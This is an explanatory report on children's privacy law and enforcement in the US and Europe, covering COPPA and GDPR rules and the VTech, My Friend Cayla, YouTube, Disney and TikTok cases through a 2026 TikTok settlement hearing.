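# What children's privacy enforcement reveals about regulating data-hungry AI products

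## How children's privacy law works in the United States and Europe

Children's privacy law governs what companies may do with information they gather from children online. The United States has a dedicated statute, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and antitrust agency, enforces it. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule*, usually called the COPPA Rule, sets out what companies must do to comply. The European Union (EU) covers children through a few provisions in its *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which applies to personal data of almost every kind, rather than through a separate law. The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU.

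When a seven-year-old asks a talking toy bear why the sky is blue, the bear records the question and sends it over the home wifi to the maker's servers, where software works out an answer for the bear to speak. The maker now has a recording of the child's voice, probably tied to an account and a device number. It might delete the recording at once, keep it to improve its speech software, or pass it to another company. The FTC would ask whether a parent had agreed before the bear started listening, while a European regulator would ask what legal ground the maker had for each use and whether it needed the recording at all.

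### Which services COPPA covers

COPPA defines a child as anyone under 13. The Rule applies to operators, the companies that run commercial websites, apps and other online services, but not to most nonprofits. An operator whose service targets children must comply for every user. The FTC judges whether a service targets children by factors such as its subject matter, animated characters, music and advertising, and by evidence of who actually uses it. The bear is an easy case. A video site or chatbot for all ages is harder, and its operator has duties only towards users it actually knows are under 13. A company that never asks users their age will have little of this knowledge, so the test is weak for a service with millions of anonymous users.

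The FTC calls a service "mixed audience" if it appeals to children but they are not its main audience. Such a service may ask each visitor's age, in a neutral way that does not encourage a false answer, and then apply COPPA only to those who say they are under 13. Visitors need only type a birth date. When the FTC (2025) last amended the Rule, some commenters asked it to require stronger proof of age, but it declined because it lacked the evidence to weigh the benefits against the burdens.

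Better proof of age also conflicted with COPPA. A photograph of a child is personal information, so an operator that estimates age from a face would need a parent's consent before it knew whether the visitor was a child. In February 2026, the FTC said it would not act against companies that collect data without parental consent to determine a user's age, provided they meet several conditions, according to the law-firm alert *FTC Announces COPPA Policy Enforcement Statement, Forthcoming Rule Review* (2026).

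The bear's maker can also be responsible for data that other companies collect. Its companion app may contain a software development kit (SDK), ready-made code from another company that can collect data on its own. If the maker benefits from letting that code collect data from children, the Rule treats the maker as having collected it. The other company also has duties under COPPA once it knows that it is collecting data directly from users of a children's service.

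### What an operator must do

Under the Rule, personal information includes a recording of a child's voice, a full name, a street-level location and a device number that can be used to track a user over time. Before collecting any of it, the maker must send a parent a direct notice of what it will collect, how it will use the data and who else will receive it. The maker must also post a similar notice online and obtain verifiable parental consent, using a method reasonably designed to ensure that the person consenting is the child's parent.

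The company still has duties after a parent consents. The parent may review the data it holds, forbid further use and order deletion. The company may not require more data from a child who wants to play than the game reasonably needs, and it must run a written security programme. It may keep the data only as long as the original purpose reasonably requires, a limit the 2025 amendments tightened. Companies can also join an FTC-approved industry scheme, called a "safe harbor", and those that follow its guidelines count as complying with most of the Rule.

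A maker could answer the question about the sky without obtaining consent. The Rule has an exception for an audio file of a child's voice when the operator collects no other personal information, uses the file only to answer the child's specific request, discloses it to no one and deletes it immediately afterwards. The exception does not cover a bear that also asks for the child's full name, or one whose maker keeps the recording overnight to train its speech software.

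### What parental consent proves

The Rule lists nine acceptable methods of obtaining consent. The five below show the range.

| Method | What the operator learns | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed form, returned by post, fax or scan | Someone signed in a parent's name | The Rule requires no check of the signature, and an older child could forge it |
| Payment card, used in a transaction | Someone has a working card, and the main account holder gets notice of the charge | The cardholder may be a grandparent, and a child may know the card details |
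| Knowledge questions | Someone can answer multiple-choice questions about a particular adult | Another relative, or anyone who has looked the adult up, may know the answers |
| Face match to an identity document | The person at the camera is the person on a genuine document | An ordinary identity card does not name the holder's children |
| Text message with a confirming step | Someone using that phone agreed | The child may have given their own number, or be holding the parent's phone |

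At best, these methods show that an adult took part, not that the adult is this child's parent. This is enough under the Rule, which requires only reasonable efforts with available technology. The face match is the strongest evidence of identity, but it also requires the most from the parent, who must give a toy company a government ID and a picture of their face. The company must delete both promptly after the match.

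How well knowledge questions verify parental consent depends on which questions a company asks. ZwillGen's *FTC Approves Knowledge-Based Authentication for COPPA Consent* (2014) explained that the FTC first approved the method at the request of a company called Imperium, whose system used facts a thief would not find in a stolen wallet. The Rule requires questions hard enough that a child of 12 or younger in the household could not reasonably find the answers. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of Play* (2021), a survey of consent methods by a Washington think tank, gives the example of asking which city the parent was born in, which many twelve-year-olds know. The standard also does not account for older siblings, so a fourteen-year-old could help a younger child answer.

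Operators can use the text message method only if they do not disclose children's data to third parties, and the same limit applies to the older email method. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2005), a notice reviewing the email method, calls this a sliding scale, under which data that stays inside the company requires weaker proof of parental consent. Because the scale measures danger by who else receives the data, a toymaker that keeps thousands of recordings for its own software and shares them with nobody can use the lightest methods on the list.

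The Future of Privacy Forum (2023) found that guardians often do not know what verifiable parental consent is or why a game needs it, and children tend to ask while a parent is cooking or driving. These parents may prove their identity without understanding what they agreed to.

### How an FTC case runs

According to Scully and Keegan's *IAPP Guide to FTC Privacy Enforcement* (2017), the FTC may begin an investigation with an access letter, a request for information that has no legal force but that companies generally answer. It can also issue a civil investigative demand, which is more formal and which a federal court can enforce like a subpoena. The company may petition the Commission to narrow or cancel the demand, but few do, probably because the petition would make a private investigation public. In a memo on its powers, the FTC (2025) adds that it can require written answers as well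 as documents, and that the law provides for serving demands on companies outside the reach of American courts, which matters when the toymaker is abroad.

The FTC cannot impose a civil penalty itself and must seek one in federal court. The *Federal Trade Commission Act* requires it to notify the Attorney General, who heads the Justice Department, before suing. If the department does not take the case within 45 days, the FTC may sue in its own name. In a typical COPPA case, the FTC refers the matter to the Justice Department, whose lawyers file a complaint and a settlement that the company has already accepted. Once a judge signs the settlement, it becomes a consent decree, a court order that the company can be punished for violating. Most COPPA cases end this way, so a judge seldom tests the allegations in the complaint.

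The penalty is often a smaller part of the order than the duties it places on the company. Under a settlement that one toymaker accepted in 2025, described by the law firm Alston & Bird (2025), the company must for ten years report within 14 days any change in its structure that may affect compliance. Over the same period, it must create records of its revenues, staff and privacy complaints, and keep each for five years. The settlement also included a $500,000 penalty, which the government suspended because the company showed it could not pay. It did not require an independent auditor, which the FTC had often demanded in earlier settlements.

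The legal maximum is far higher. The FTC's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025) sets it at $53,088 per violation. The figure normally rises with inflation each January, but the White House budget office cancelled the 2026 increases across the government in April of that year, according to the FCC's *Enforcement Bureau Affirms Cancellation of Adjustments of Civil Monetary Penalties for Inflation* (2026), so the 2025 amount still applies. If a court counted each child as one violation, the maximum for a toy with 10,000 young users would be about $531 million. This limits what the government can seek in litigation, but it is a poor predictor of what a company will pay in a settlement.

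### What the GDPR asks instead

COPPA relies on parental consent and protects only children under 13. A wider online-safety bill had passed the House of Representatives by late June 2026 but faced a competing Senate measure, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). The GDPR protects people of every age. It doesn't define "child", but the Irish and British regulators take the word to mean anyone under 18, so a sixteen-year-old, who is too old for COPPA, can still claim the special protection given to children. Under the GDPR, parental consent is only one of several legal grounds for using a child's data.

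Article 6 requires a lawful basis for each use of personal data and lists six. Three of them, covering legal obligations, threats to life and public tasks, will rarely apply to a toy. The other three are consent, a contract with the person whose data it is, and the company's "legitimate interests". The bear's maker might argue that it needs the recording to perform a contract, though national law decides whether a seven-year-old can make one. It might also claim a legitimate interest in using the recording to improve its speech software. That claim fails if the person's interests outweigh the company's, which Article 6 treats as most likely when the person is a child. European parents have less control than American parents in one respect, because a maker with a valid basis other than consent does not need to ask their permission.

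Article 8 of the GDPR applies when a company relies on consent and offers its online service directly to a child. Children can consent for themselves from age 16. For younger children, someone with parental responsibility must give or authorise consent. Countries may lower the threshold to as low as 13. Germany and Ireland kept 16, France chose 15, and the British text of the article, *Conditions applicable to child's consent in relation to information society services* (2016), uses 13. The company must make reasonable efforts to verify the parent's role, but the GDPR has no list of approved methods like the American one.

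Consent does not settle the matter, because the principles in Article 5 apply whatever the lawful basis:

- Purpose limitation: the maker must collect data for stated purposes and not use it later in ways incompatible with them.
- Data minimisation: it may handle only the data those purposes require.
- Storage limitation: it may keep data in identifiable form only as long as they require.

Under the GDPR, the maker must be able to show that it complies. A parent's consent therefore doesn't make it lawful for a toy bear to record all day in order to answer three questions. COPPA's limit on how long companies can keep children's data is close to the GDPR's storage limitation principle, so the two systems differ less on this point than their reputations suggest.

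Article 25 applies these principles to product design. The company must build in safeguards from the start, and its default settings must limit how much data it collects, how long it stores the data and who can see it. For the bear, that could mean a microphone that stays off until the child presses a button. A social network cannot make a profile public unless the user chooses to.

The maximum fine under Article 83 depends on which article a company breaks. For the basic principles and lawful basis in Articles 5 and 6, it is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with €10 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €400 million. For Articles 8 and 25, it is €10 million or 2%, whichever is higher. Because Article 8, the one article specifically about children's consent, carries the lower cap, a regulator that wants a large fine has reason to rely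 on the general principles as well. Within the cap, the regulator must weigh the gravity and duration of the breach, the number of people affected and whether the company acted on purpose. It can also order erasure, ban a use of data, or suspend transfers to another country. Unlike the FTC, it does not generally have to ask a court first.

### Why so many cases go to Ireland

Each EU country has its own data protection authority, and a popular app will have users in every country. Article 56 of the GDPR gives the lead on a company's cross-border cases to the authority in the country of its main establishment, which is normally its central administration in the EU. Google, Meta and TikTok all have their European headquarters in Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads on some of the services that children use most.

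The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the lead authority rejects a reasoned objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, made up of the national regulators. The Board decides by a two-thirds majority, normally within one or two months, and the Irish regulator must then base its final decision on that ruling. The company deals with one regulator and receives one decision for the whole Union. But children in Spain or Poland depend heavily on how quickly the Irish regulator opens a case and how far it pursues it.

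National regulators do not always have to wait for the lead authority. In urgent cases, any authority concerned may impose measures on its own territory for up to three months. A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so each national regulator can act against it alone.

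## VTech and My Friend Cayla: the first connected toys

VTech and Genesis, two of the first toymakers to face regulators over internet-connected toys, both had ties to Hong Kong. VTech sells tablets and other learning devices for young children, and in November 2015 a hacker copied its customers' data. Genesis sold My Friend Cayla, a talking doll that Germany banned in February 2017. The GDPR did not apply until May 2018, so German and French authorities used older national laws.

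### The breach at VTech

Families used VTech's devices with Learning Lodge, an online store for games and e-books. One of its apps, Kid Connect, let children send texts, photos and voice messages to contacts a parent had approved. To register, parents gave VTech their name, home address and email, along with the child's name, gender and date of birth.

The hacker first got in on 12 November by SQL injection, a well-known trick in which an attacker enters database commands where a website expects ordinary text. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Connected toy manufacturer improves safeguards to adequately protect children's information* (2018), he found working passwords in a test system and used them to reach the live customer data. VTech had no system for detecting intruders and first heard of the breach when a journalist emailed on 23 November. VTech (2018)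 says it confirmed the breach on 26 November, began telling customers the next day and suspended the services on 29 November.

VTech could not tell exactly what the hacker had copied, so it assumed he had taken everything on the affected servers. This included children's photos, voice recordings and chats with their parents, as well as the parents' addresses, passwords and security questions. VTech had encrypted the photos and recordings, but the hacker also reached the servers where it kept the decryption keys, and he decrypted at least some of the files. The FTC pointed out that VTech's records linked children to their parents, so someone with a child's photo could also have found the child's home address.

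The FTC (2018) reported that about 2.25 million parents had Learning Lodge accounts for nearly 3 million children, which is close to VTech's own totals for the United States. Worldwide, VTech counted 4.86 million parent accounts and 6.37 million child profiles. The profiles held only a name, a gender and a birth date. The more revealing material came from Kid Connect, where the FTC counted about 638,000 child accounts and VTech counted 1.2 million worldwide.

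VTech told the Canadian regulator that the hacker had only wanted to expose its weak security. He passed some of the data to a reporter, and VTech had no indication that he gave it to anyone else. British police gave a 22-year-old man a formal caution in November 2016.

### What the FTC required of VTech

In January 2018, the FTC announced a settlement with VTech in its first case about connected toys. The agency alleged that VTech had failed to give parents proper notice, obtain verifiable consent or take reasonable steps to protect the data, and had made a false claim about encryption.

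VTech faced the consent charge even though a parent was supposed to open an account before a child could use Kid Connect, because the company had no adequate way to check that the person registering was a parent rather than a child. VTech called these violations "technical" and said it had designed the service so that parents knew what it collected and controlled whom their children could contact. It has a point, since most of the people who registered were probably parents. But a parent does not learn that VTech stores the messages by approving a list of contacts.

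VTech's privacy policy also described its online services as intended for adults. The FTC instead considered the devices, which VTech generally marketed for ages three to nine, and treated Kid Connect as a children's service, according to the law firm WilmerHale. A toymaker therefore cannot avoid COPPA by pointing out that adults buy the toys.

The policy stated that "in most cases" VTech would encrypt registration data on its way to the company. The FTC alleged that VTech encrypted none of it. This charge relied on the *Federal Trade Commission Act*'s general ban on deceptive business practices, not on COPPA. The charge was simple to prove, but only because VTech had made a promise about encryption. Without it, the FTC would have had to rely on the COPPA Rule's requirement of reasonable security.

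VTech paid $650,000, or about one dollar for each child's Kid Connect account that the FTC counted. The maximum penalty at the time was $40,654 per violation, according to WilmerHale. If a court had treated each account as one violation, the theoretical limit would have been about $26 billion. VTech neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

The duties in the order last much longer. The settlement, attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiff's Unopposed Motion for Entry of the Stipulated Order* (2018), requires VTech to run a written security programme, with a named employee in charge, regular tests of its safeguards, and contracts that require suppliers to protect the data. An independent professional must assess the programme after the first 180 days and then every two years for 20 years. VTech must send the FTC the first assessment but the later ones only if the agency asks,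 so the value of those later assessments depends partly on whether the agency requests them.

The order does not specifically require VTech to delete data. The FTC also did not charge VTech with keeping data too long, although the COPPA Rule already limited retention in 2015. VTech said it stored certain messages and photos to make sure they reached their intended recipients, a purpose that ends once they arrive. The company deleted all bulletin-board posts and unsent messages before it reopened Kid Connect. The order forbids future violations of the COPPA Rule, including its retention limit, but VTech already had to follow that rule.

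### What Canada and Hong Kong did

The Canadian investigation began with a complaint from a father who owned several VTech toys. The breach affected more than 316,000 Canadian children and 237,000 adults. The privacy commissioner's office found five failings:

- VTech did not test its systems regularly for known weaknesses.
- Staff shared accounts, and some administrators had access across several networks.
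- The company stored some data as plain text and protected passwords with outdated methods.
- It did not monitor its network well enough to notice large amounts of data leaving.
- It had no overall security policy.

The office declared the complaint "well-founded and resolved" because VTech had fixed these problems by then. The American audits gave it further confidence, and WilmerHale reported that the office did not seek its own compliance agreement because VTech had already made binding commitments to the FTC. This avoided duplicate work, but the order appears to cover the VTech companies only to the extent that they market to US consumers. Canadian families benefit from it if VTech runs the same systems for both countries.

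Hong Kong's privacy regulator, the PCPD (2015), opened a compliance check on 1 December 2015 to find out whether VTech had taken proper steps to protect the data before the leak and what it had done since. The regulator worked with its Canadian counterpart but does not appear to have published its findings. It could order a company to correct a breach, but the company committed an offence only if it ignored the order. The maximum penalty was a fine of HK$50,000 (about US$6,400) and two years' imprisonment. In an annual report, the commissioner observed that the PCPD, unlike many foreign regulators, could not impose fines itself.

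### How Cayla listened

Cayla looked like an ordinary doll but contained a microphone. When a child asked a question, the doll connected over Bluetooth, a short-range radio link, to an app on a nearby phone or tablet. Snopes (2017) explained that the app exchanged data over the internet with an outside speech-recognition company, which let the doll converse and answer questions. That company was Nuance Communications. Genesis also sold a toy robot, i-Que, that worked in much the same way.

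A stranger nearby could connect to the doll over Bluetooth and listen to the room, or speak to the child through it, without accessing Nuance's servers or the family's account. Genesis could have fixed this without changing anything about the recordings it sent to Nuance.

The Norwegian Consumer Council, a public consumer watchdog, tested the toys in 2016 and found security flaws. On 6 December that year, consumer groups announced complaints to the FTC and to French and other European authorities, as *'Spy' toys face complaints from EU, US watchdogs* (2016) reported. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, led the FTC complaint, joined by three other organisations. The four groups accused Genesis and Nuance of violating COPPA and of unfairly and deceptively collecting, using and sharing audio files of children's voices, according to the Consumer Federation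 of America's *Consumer and Privacy Groups Demand Action on Toys That Spy on Children* (2017).

The complaint had some quick effects. Walmart and Toys "R" Us withdrew the toys, and Senator Edward Markey began an inquiry into both companies' data practices, EPIC (2017) reported. The FTC confirmed on 10 January 2017 that it was reviewing the complaint, according to the law firm King & Spalding. But American families could still buy the doll in February, and in December the groups asked the agency again to act. Three weeks later, the FTC announced its settlement with VTech. It appears never to have brought a case against Genesis or Nuance. VTech was perhaps the easier target because a hacker had already shown that its security did not work, while a case about Cayla would have required the FTC to establish what Nuance did with the recordings.

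### Germany bans the doll

Germany's telecoms regulator acted much faster. On 17 February 2017, about ten weeks after the complaints, the Bundesnetzagentur (2017) announced that it had banned Cayla as a concealed surveillance device. It relied on section 90 of the German Telecommunications Act, which covers objects that look like something else and whose appearance or function makes them particularly suitable for secretly recording private speech or taking pictures. The section prohibits making, importing, distributing or even possessing such a device, according to the law firm CMS's commentary *Can high-tech toys turn your child into James Bond?*

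Parental consent is irrelevant to this test. A mother who fully understood how Cayla worked and approved of it still could not lawfully own one. The regulator did not have to prove that anyone had eavesdropped through a doll, or find out what Genesis and Nuance had stored. It also did not need a foreign manufacturer's cooperation, because it could work with distributors in Germany to take the doll off the market.

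The regulator was gentler with families who already had the doll. EPIC's *German Agency Tells Parents to Destroy "My Friend Cayla" Dolls* (2017) reported that the agency told parents to destroy the toy, but the regulator said in its own announcement that it assumed parents would make sure the doll posed no risk. It had not asked shops for buyers' names and planned no proceedings against parents, though it left any criminal liability to prosecutors.

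The same test also limits the ban. An easily recognised smart speaker would probably fall outside section 90, even if it recorded more of a child's speech than Cayla did. However, the regulator does not confine the section to devices disguised as dolls, and later applied it to children's smartwatches.

### France serves notice on the maker

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, treated Cayla as a privacy case. According to Privacy International's *French DPA demands security fixes to connected toys*, it inspected the toys online in January and November 2017 and sent a questionnaire to Genesis's headquarters in Hong Kong. It found the same security failures that others had reported. As the security company Bitdefender noted, it also found that the audio could reveal names and addresses.

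The authority then served a formal notice on Genesis Industries Limited, the Hong Kong manufacturer, giving it two months to comply with the French data protection act of 1978. The law firm CMS dates the decision to 20 November 2017. A formal notice is a warning with a deadline, so Genesis paid no fine at this stage.

The company dealt with several of the problems. After further checks, the authority concluded that use of the toys no longer involved processing data under the French act and closed the case, according to the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). This gave French children some protection, but other toymakers learned little about how a talking doll could lawfully handle a child's speech.

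### What the settlement and the ban left open

The FTC's settlement, which came more than two years after the breach, required VTech to run its service with better security and a proper check on who was giving consent. It applied to the company's later products as well as to Kid Connect, which was fully back online by January 2018. The German ban dealt with a microphone that people in the room would not notice. It worked quickly, but it applied only in Germany and only to the device, and did not affect recordings that Genesis or Nuance might already have held.

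Neither remedy settled whether a company may use children's recordings to improve speech recognition. The VTech case gave the FTC little reason to consider the question, since Kid Connect's recordings were messages between children and their contacts, and the agency did not accuse VTech of training software on them. The question was harder to avoid with Cayla because the doll sent children's speech to a company that sold speech-recognition software, and recordings of children help such software understand them better. Neowin's *FTC complaint says kid's toys "spy" by recording, storing audio* described the recordings as a possible second source of profit for Genesis and Nuance. Makers of toys that use language models now have a similar incentive.

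COPPA offered a way to examine this, since a company that keeps recordings for training cannot rely on the exception for short-lived audio and needs a parent's consent. But the FTC brought no case against Genesis or Nuance, so it never had to decide whether parents had agreed to such a use. Section 90 did not address that question, so Cayla might have been legal to sell in Germany with a visible microphone and a secure Bluetooth link, even if it sent the same recordings to Nuance.

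## YouTube, Disney and TikTok: children on services open to everyone

Children clearly talked to Cayla and sent messages from VTech's tablets. YouTube and TikTok, by contrast, serve people of all ages and set a minimum age of 13 for an ordinary account. Millions of younger children have used them anyway, but COPPA makes it hard to hold the companies responsible.

### Why a general service can escape COPPA

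The difficulty is that COPPA applies to a service open to all ages only if the company has actual knowledge that a user is under 13. Congress did not extend the law to companies that should have known. If a ten-year-old types a false birth date, the company can usually rely on it and has no duty to investigate. A company that doesn't look for children can keep their data and the advertising revenue it brings in, because once it finds them, it must do the work of getting each parent's consent or delete the data.

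The COPPA Rule eases this problem by covering any part of a service that targets children, so a general video site with a cartoon section must comply for that section. A large platform can also have the same duties as an SDK company that knows it is collecting data from a children's app. In both situations, the government can build its case on the content without proving what the company knew about any particular viewer.

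### YouTube's pitch to toymakers

In September 2019, Google and its subsidiary YouTube agreed to pay $170 million to settle a COPPA case brought jointly by the FTC and New York's attorney general. Of that, $136 million went to the FTC and $34 million to New York. The FTC and New York treated each YouTube channel as a separate online service. A channel of nursery rhymes was therefore a children's service run by its owner, and YouTube was collecting data directly from the people who watched it. If YouTube knew that a channel was for children, it had to comply with COPPA, even if it knew nothing about the viewers.

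Much of the evidence came from Google's sales material. Its staff had told Mattel, the maker of Barbie, that YouTube beat the top television channels at reaching children aged 6 to 11. They told Hasbro, another toymaker, that it was the website children visited most. Google also rated videos by age, with a category for content meant for children up to seven. Yet when an advertising company asked about COPPA, a Google employee replied that YouTube had no users under 13, so no channel needed to comply. The presentations made it very hard for Google to claim that it did not know the channels were for children, though they did not identify any individual child and might have proved little in a case about individual users.

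People can watch YouTube without giving a name, so the case also depended on what counts as personal information. YouTube used cookies, small files that let a company recognise the same browser again, to track viewers of children's channels across the internet and target ads at them. The COPPA Rule has treated these identifiers as personal information since 2013, and YouTube would have had a much better defence before then. A company may collect such an identifier without a parent's consent if it collects no other personal information and uses the identifier only to run the service. This exception allows the company to show a toy ad next to a toy video, but not to build a profile of the viewer.

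The settlement required YouTube to build a system for channel owners to state whether their videos are for children, which became the "made for kids" label. When a video carries the label, YouTube treats every viewer as a child and switches off personalised ads and comments. It therefore treats a grandmother watching nursery rhymes as a child, but not a nine-year-old watching video-game commentary for general audiences. The advantage is that YouTube does not have to ask anyone's age.

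Two of the five FTC commissioners voted against the settlement. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, objected that it relied on channel owners to label their own videos, even though they often earn less when they label a children's video truthfully. She wanted the order to make YouTube look for wrongly labelled videos itself.

### Disney's wrong labels

Slaughter's worry proved justified at Disney, which could easily afford to label its videos properly. Disney posts film clips, songs and stories on many YouTube channels. According to the FTC, the company labelled whole channels rather than individual videos, so children's clips on a channel marked "not made for kids" carried the wrong label. In June 2020, YouTube told Disney that it had corrected the labels on more than 300 videos, including some from *Frozen* and *Toy Story*, but Disney kept labelling by channel.

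The wrong labels let YouTube collect viewers' data for targeted ads, and Disney received part of the revenue. Disney did not place the cookies itself, but the COPPA Rule made it responsible for them, as it does a toymaker that benefits from an SDK in its app. Disney agreed to pay $10 million in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *TikTok pays $400 million* (2026). A federal court approved the order that December.

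For ten years, Disney must check whether each video it posts to YouTube should carry the children's label. The duty ends early if YouTube stops offering the label, or if it adopts age assurance that can determine the age, age range or age category of all its users. The reasoning is that YouTube would then no longer need to guess from a video who is watching it. But this makes Disney's duty depend on another company's decision, and YouTube's age categories may not separate out children under 13, the group COPPA covers. In August 2025, YouTube began using software to estimate which American account holders are under 18. The software does not single out children under 13 or cover people who watch without signing in, so it probably does not meet the age-assurance condition yet.

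### The Musical.ly decree

Labels work less well on TikTok, where children post videos as well as watch them and one feed mixes material for all ages. TikTok's American legal troubles began with Musical.ly, an app launched in 2014 for making short videos set to music. Until October 2016, the app had a page listing other users within 50 miles, and anyone could follow or message them, PPC Land reported. Musical.ly did not ask new users their age until July 2017. The Chinese company ByteDance bought it late that year and merged it into TikTok in August 2018.

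The Justice Department sued Musical.ly in February 2019 on behalf of the FTC. According to Rijo (2026), in *DOJ's $100m bid to lift TikTok child privacy order faces rejection*, the department alleged that the company had received thousands of complaints from parents whose children had opened accounts without their knowledge. Such complaints are better evidence of actual knowledge than a sales presentation, because a parent who complains is telling the company about a particular child. Musical.ly settled for $5.7 million, then a record for a COPPA case.

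The U.S. Department of Justice's *[Proposed] Stipulated Order for Civil Penalties, Permanent Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) set out what Musical.ly had to delete. The company could destroy the personal information in every existing account, or sort the accounts by age if it ran a service that appealed to children without being mainly for them. If it sorted them, these rules applied:

- For users under 13, it had to destroy their information, but could first move their videos to their own phones if they agreed.
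- For older users who had joined before they were 13, it had to destroy whatever it had collected while they were children.
- If it could not establish a user's age within 45 days, it had to take the information offline, stop using it, and destroy it within a year of the order.

Musical.ly could keep any child's data if a parent gave verifiable consent. The deletion requirements covered personal information but not the recommendation algorithms trained on it.

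A court entered the decree on 27 March 2019. It bans further COPPA violations indefinitely. For ten years, the company must also report changes in its structure and create compliance records, and it must keep each record for five years. Under the proposed order, Musical.ly admitted none of the allegations, but the FTC could treat them as true, without further proof, in any later civil suit it brought.

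### How children got past TikTok's age gate

In August 2024, the government sued ByteDance and TikTok for allegedly breaking COPPA again and violating the 2019 decree. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2024) describes in unusual detail how an age check can fail, though the case settled before any court tested the allegations.

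TikTok required new users to enter a birth date. Those who gave an age under 13 went into Kids Mode, where they could watch videos but not post them or send messages. Everyone else got an ordinary account. Until at least late 2020, however, a child who had entered a true birth date could start again, enter an earlier one and get an ordinary account, even though TikTok had just learned the child's age.

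Until at least May 2022, children could also avoid giving TikTok a birth date by signing up with an account from another service, such as Instagram or Google. Instagram did not ask for birth dates until December 2019. Google allowed accounts for children under 13 with a parent's consent, but that consent covered Google's service, not TikTok's. Internally, TikTok classed accounts created this way as "age unknown". These accounts, along with other gaps in its age checks, left TikTok with millions of users whose age it did not know. Employees were calling this sign-up method a loophole in early 2021, more than a year before TikTok closed it.

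TikTok did not fully protect children who gave their real age either. It did not notify parents about Kids Mode accounts or ask for their consent, yet it collected device identifiers and built profiles of what the children did. Until at least mid-2020, it shared some of this data with Facebook and the marketing firm AppsFlyer, partly to win back children who had stopped using the app. It also required children to give an email address when they reported a problem. Between February 2019 and July 2022, it collected more than 300,000 such reports, and it kept the addresses after dealing with the reports.

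### What TikTok knew about its users

The government argued that TikTok's service was partly directed to children and that TikTok had actual knowledge of individual child users. The second claim relied heavily on how TikTok responded when someone told it about a child user.

Parents often failed to get TikTok to delete a child's account. Reviewers looked for an explicit statement in the profile, such as "I am 9 years old", and ignored other evidence. If they did not find one, TikTok sent the parent a second form to sign under penalty of perjury, even if the parent had already given all the information. In 2018, the executive responsible for child safety in the United States warned TikTok's then chief executive that if the parent did not reply, "then we have actual knowledge of underage user and took no action!" Of about 1,700 children's accounts that had drawn complaints and deletion requests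 between March 2019 and December 2020, roughly 500 were still active in November 2021.

TikTok's own moderators also found children. In some periods, they spent an average of five to seven seconds on each account flagged by a keyword search. Other moderators reviewed videos and could mark one as showing a child under 13, which should have sent the account to a team that could delete it. This referral did not work until at least October 2022. The government estimated that millions of accounts were involved, although TikTok had not kept the records needed to count them.

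These examples are strong evidence because they connect an employee or a parent's report to a particular account. According to the government's population figures, TikTok classified millions more Americans as 14 or younger in 2020 than there were 13- and 14-year-olds in the country, so many of those users must have been under 13. This supports the claim that TikTok attracted children but does not identify which accounts were theirs.

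TikTok's advertising software falls somewhere between the two kinds of evidence. TikTok estimated users' ages from their behaviour and called the estimate "grade level". In a November 2019 message, an employee described it as more accurate than the birth dates people typed, and said he had used it in a search so that the results would include many users under 13. But TikTok did not use it to find and remove children. By 2020, the lowest age group was under 15, and TikTok later raised it to under 16, so the software could not label anyone as under 13. The government said TikTok appeared to have designed the groups to avoid knowing which users were under 13. Advertisers have ordinary reasons to group teenagers together, so the age groups alone do not prove this. The 2019 message makes the government's explanation more plausible, since it suggests the software could previously pick out younger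 children.

The decree helped the government find some of this. In June 2020, TikTok told the FTC that in May 2019 it had taken offline the accounts that had no age check, that it had not used their data, and that it had finished deleting the children's data covered by the decree. An executive certified the statement under penalty of perjury. After the FTC asked more questions, TikTok acknowledged that it had kept and used some of the data. Without an order requiring TikTok to report on its deletions, the FTC might never have asked. But the order did not stop the conduct, and the government sued more than four years after the false statement.

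### The $400 million settlement and Judge Wu

On 21 August 2026, the government announced that TikTok and ByteDance would settle. TikTok would pay $300 million immediately and another $100 million if a court ended the Musical.ly decree (U.S. Department of Justice, *Justice Department Secures $400M Settlement with TikTok and ByteDance*, 2026). The settlement included no finding of liability.

The full sum is about 70 times the 2019 penalty, but TikTok is a much larger company than Musical.ly was. Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, an American group that campaigns against marketing to children, put TikTok's annual revenue at $33 billion, according to ComplexDiscovery's *DOJ ties a quarter of TikTok's $400 million*. If that figure is right, $400 million is less than five days' revenue. Hinkle also compared the deal with the FTC's 2022 settlement with Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*. Epic paid $275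 million over children's privacy and had to turn off voice and text chat by default for children and teenagers. Fairplay's *Statement on the DOJ's $400 million settlement with TikTok & ByteDance* (2026) objected that TikTok would not have to do anything to protect children beyond what existing law requires.

The government asked the court to end the decree mainly because TikTok's American business had changed hands. An American-controlled joint venture, in which ByteDance holds 19.9%, has run it since January 2026. The government argued that the new company should not remain under an order about what a different owner had done years earlier. It added that COPPA would still apply to TikTok without the decree. This is true, but the decree makes the law easier to enforce. It requires TikTok to keep records and give the government access to them. It also lets a court punish a violation as contempt,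 whereas without the decree the government would have to begin a new case.

A TikTok employee described the company's current age checks in a sworn statement, which PPC Land summarised. Every new user must now enter a birth date on TikTok itself. In 2023 and 2024, TikTok asked everyone whose birth date it lacked to provide one, and banned those who did not answer or said they were under 13. Software looks for signs of younger users, and people review the accounts it flags. The statement included no estimate of how many children remain on TikTok or how often TikTok bans teenagers by mistake.

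Judge George Wu, who was also handling the 2024 case, was not persuaded. In a tentative ruling on 18 September, he wrote that the court "cannot determine that it constitutes a durable remedy" (CP24, *U.S. judge signals rejection of part of TikTok privacy settlement*, 2026). *A judge won't lift the order TikTok priced at $100m* (Constantin, 2026) reports that neither TikTok nor the government had shown that events had made the decree's duties unnecessary. At the hearing on 21 September, Wu said he would not end the decree just because the Justice Department asked him to (Law360, *'So What?'*).

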